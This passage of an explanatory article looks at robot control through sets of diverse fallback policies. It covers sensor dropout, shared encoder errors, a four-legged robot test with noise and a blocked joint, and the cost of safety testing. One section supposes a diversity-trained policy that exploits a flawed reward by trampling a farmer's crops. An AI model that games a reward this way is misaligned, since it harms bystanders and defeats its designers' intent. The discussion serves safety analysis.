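0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.8) = 0,

so the joint does not move at all. Selection by trial could avoid this by running the unaffected network alone. Lemmel and colleagues tested only blended actions, so it is unclear how well that would work.

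A fallback could also ignore the camera. The policies in *Reward as Observation* (2026) receive only rewards and actions, and they did almost as well after the image colours changed. But such a policy needs a reliable reward signal during use, which a robot may not have outside its simulator.

Another option is to train one policy to manage without some of its sensors. Liu, Siravuru and colleagues (2017), in *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation*, did this for a simulated racing car by switching off sensors during training. Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, tested a similar idea on a real two-armed robot. An ordinary policy's successes fell from 14 to 2 out of 30 when vision cut out intermittently. The researchers trained another policy by switching off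 whichever sensor it relied on most and encouraging it to spread its reliance across sensors. That policy succeeded 15 times with the same intermittent vision loss. Switching off sensors at random, without that encouragement, produced policies that failed many tasks even when vision worked.

### Several policies in one network

SMERL, DOMiNO and DUPLEX each store all their policies in one network, so a single error in it can affect the whole set. Suppose the network's early layers estimate how far a robot is leaning, and an unfamiliar sensor reading makes the estimate 20 degrees too high. Every policy may then try to correct a fall that isn't happening. Switching policies might change how the robot reacts, but it would not correct the estimate unless the network had learned to calculate the lean differently for each policy.

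Separately trained networks do not share an encoder, the part of a network that turns observations into internal features. But they can still learn the same mistake, as the letter-recognition networks did. In that experiment, using different training data reduced the correlation between errors much more than using a different network design. This suggests that fallbacks should also learn from different experience, which they partly do if they take different routes. Separate networks usually need more training, though, because each robot policy has to learn basic skills such as balance from scratch.

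### Noise and a blocked joint on a legged robot

Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, tested a set of behaviours with noisy observations and with a physical fault. ANYmal, a simulated four-legged robot, had to reach any one of four goals in different directions. Its initial policy imitated examples of walking to all four. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot succeeded more often but walked to only one goal.

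To keep the other behaviours, Longhini and colleagues added the same kind of diversity reward as SMERL, but with a fixed weight and no return margin. They call each behaviour a mode, which in this task means walking to a particular goal. In one test, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the observations, and in another they immobilised the first joint of one leg. The table gives the success rates and, in brackets, the number of modes that succeeded at least 80 per cent of the time.

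| Policy | Noisy observations | Immobilised joint |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 32% (0) | 5% (0) |
| Ordinary further training | 100% (1) | 98% (1) |
| Further training with a diversity reward | 96% (4) | 69% (2) |

With the joint immobilised, the four modes in the diverse set had success rates of 0.02, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.98. A robot using the first mode when the joint failed could raise its success rate from 0.02 to 0.98 by switching to the fourth.

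But the extra modes did not make the robot more successful, since the single-mode policy succeeded 98 per cent of the time. Both policies had also trained further under the same noise or joint fault, so these results do not show how fallbacks would handle a fault they had never encountered. The initial policy had no such training, and its success rate fell from 41 per cent to 32 per cent with noise and to 5 per cent with the immobilised joint. Switching modes also changes the robot's destination, so it would not help if the robot had to reach a particular goal.

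The noise test is also easier to handle than many real sensor faults. Random errors partly cancel out over several steps, but a misaligned sensor keeps biasing every policy in the same direction.

### Changes that leave no workable gait

When Longhini and colleagues blocked the second joint instead, the robot fell immediately. They left this fault out of their tests because no variety of behaviour remained.

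In the tests by Kumar and colleagues, all five HalfCheetah policies also did badly under a force of 900, with returns between −1,238 and −1,425.

A robot with a damaged leg might still be able to move by dragging it. But on an undamaged robot, that gait could be too slow to fall within the return margin, so training would not keep it. A wider margin could allow such gaits, but in a small set they would replace faster fallbacks. Cully and colleagues avoided this trade-off by using a repertoire of about 13,000 gaits with no return margin.

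### More ways to earn a flawed reward

A return margin is useful only if the reward measures what the designer wants. Kumar and colleagues warn that a reward may not fully match the intended behaviour, which makes a policy's behaviour hard to predict. Their method learns several ways to earn that reward, so it has the same problem. Leon and colleagues warn that diversity training might produce unethical behaviour that is harder to predict.

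For example, suppose each step in the forest gives a reward of −1, the usual path takes 10 steps and the alternative path takes 12. A third route takes 11 steps but goes through a farmer's crops, and the reward does not penalise trampling them. Ordinary training would produce a policy that takes the 10-step path, so the missing penalty would do no harm. A diversity reward could lead another policy to learn the route through the crops, because that route is different and its return is within a margin of 3 of the best. If a tree then blocked the usual path, selection by trial would pick the route through the crops over the 12-step path because its return is higher.

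Larger sets are more likely to include a policy that exploits a flaw in the reward. If each fallback had an independent 5 per cent chance of doing so, 23 per cent of sets with five fallbacks and 40 per cent of sets with ten would contain at least one such policy. A narrower near-optimality margin would not necessarily exclude these policies, since exploiting a flaw can earn a high return.

Inspecting the policies before use could reveal flaws in the reward. A designer who saw a route through the crops could add the missing penalty and train the set again. With a single policy, the designer might not discover the flaw until the environment changed.

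### The cost of checking more policies

Diversity training takes more computation as the set grows. Leon and colleagues note that DUPLEX has to compare every pair of policies, or 45 pairs for ten policies and 190 for twenty. They also leave open whether more than twenty policies could still differ meaningfully.

Each policy also needs its own safety tests. About 300 crossings without a collision would show that a single policy's collision rate is below 1 per cent, but testing five policies gives a dangerous one more chances to pass by luck. Gottschalk and colleagues use a standard correction that divides the allowed 5 per cent chance of error among the parts being tested. With this correction, each of the five policies would need about 460 crossings without a collision, or 2,300 in total. A designer would have to repeat these tests for each changed environment in which the policies needed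 to be safe.

If two policies failed independently, showing that each fails in fewer than 1 in 100 crossings would be enough to show that both fail together in fewer than 1 in 10,000. This would take about 370 crossings per policy without a failure, whereas testing for joint failures directly would take about 30,000. But Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing the failures to be nearly independent takes roughly as much data as the direct test.

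### Looking for shared failures before use

Simulated faults can reveal some common causes without so many trials. Suppose a designer tests three policies under five equally likely faults. Policy A fails under faults 1 and 2, B under 1 and 3, and C under 3, 4 and 5. A and B are the best individual policies, but fault 1 stops both. A and C are a better pair because no fault stops both, even though C has the most failures.

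*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) offers a more systematic check for sensor faults, calculating how far the observation model can change before a policy's expected return might fall below a chosen limit. A designer could use this to reject fallbacks that tolerate only small errors. But two policies with a high tolerance could still fail under the same larger error, so the designer would also need to test them together.

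A fault that nobody thought to simulate could still make every policy fail. Selection by trial would then pick the one that failed least badly, as it would for HalfCheetah under a force of 900. If the trials required a minimum return, the agent could reject the whole set and use a separate emergency response, such as stopping, if one is available.
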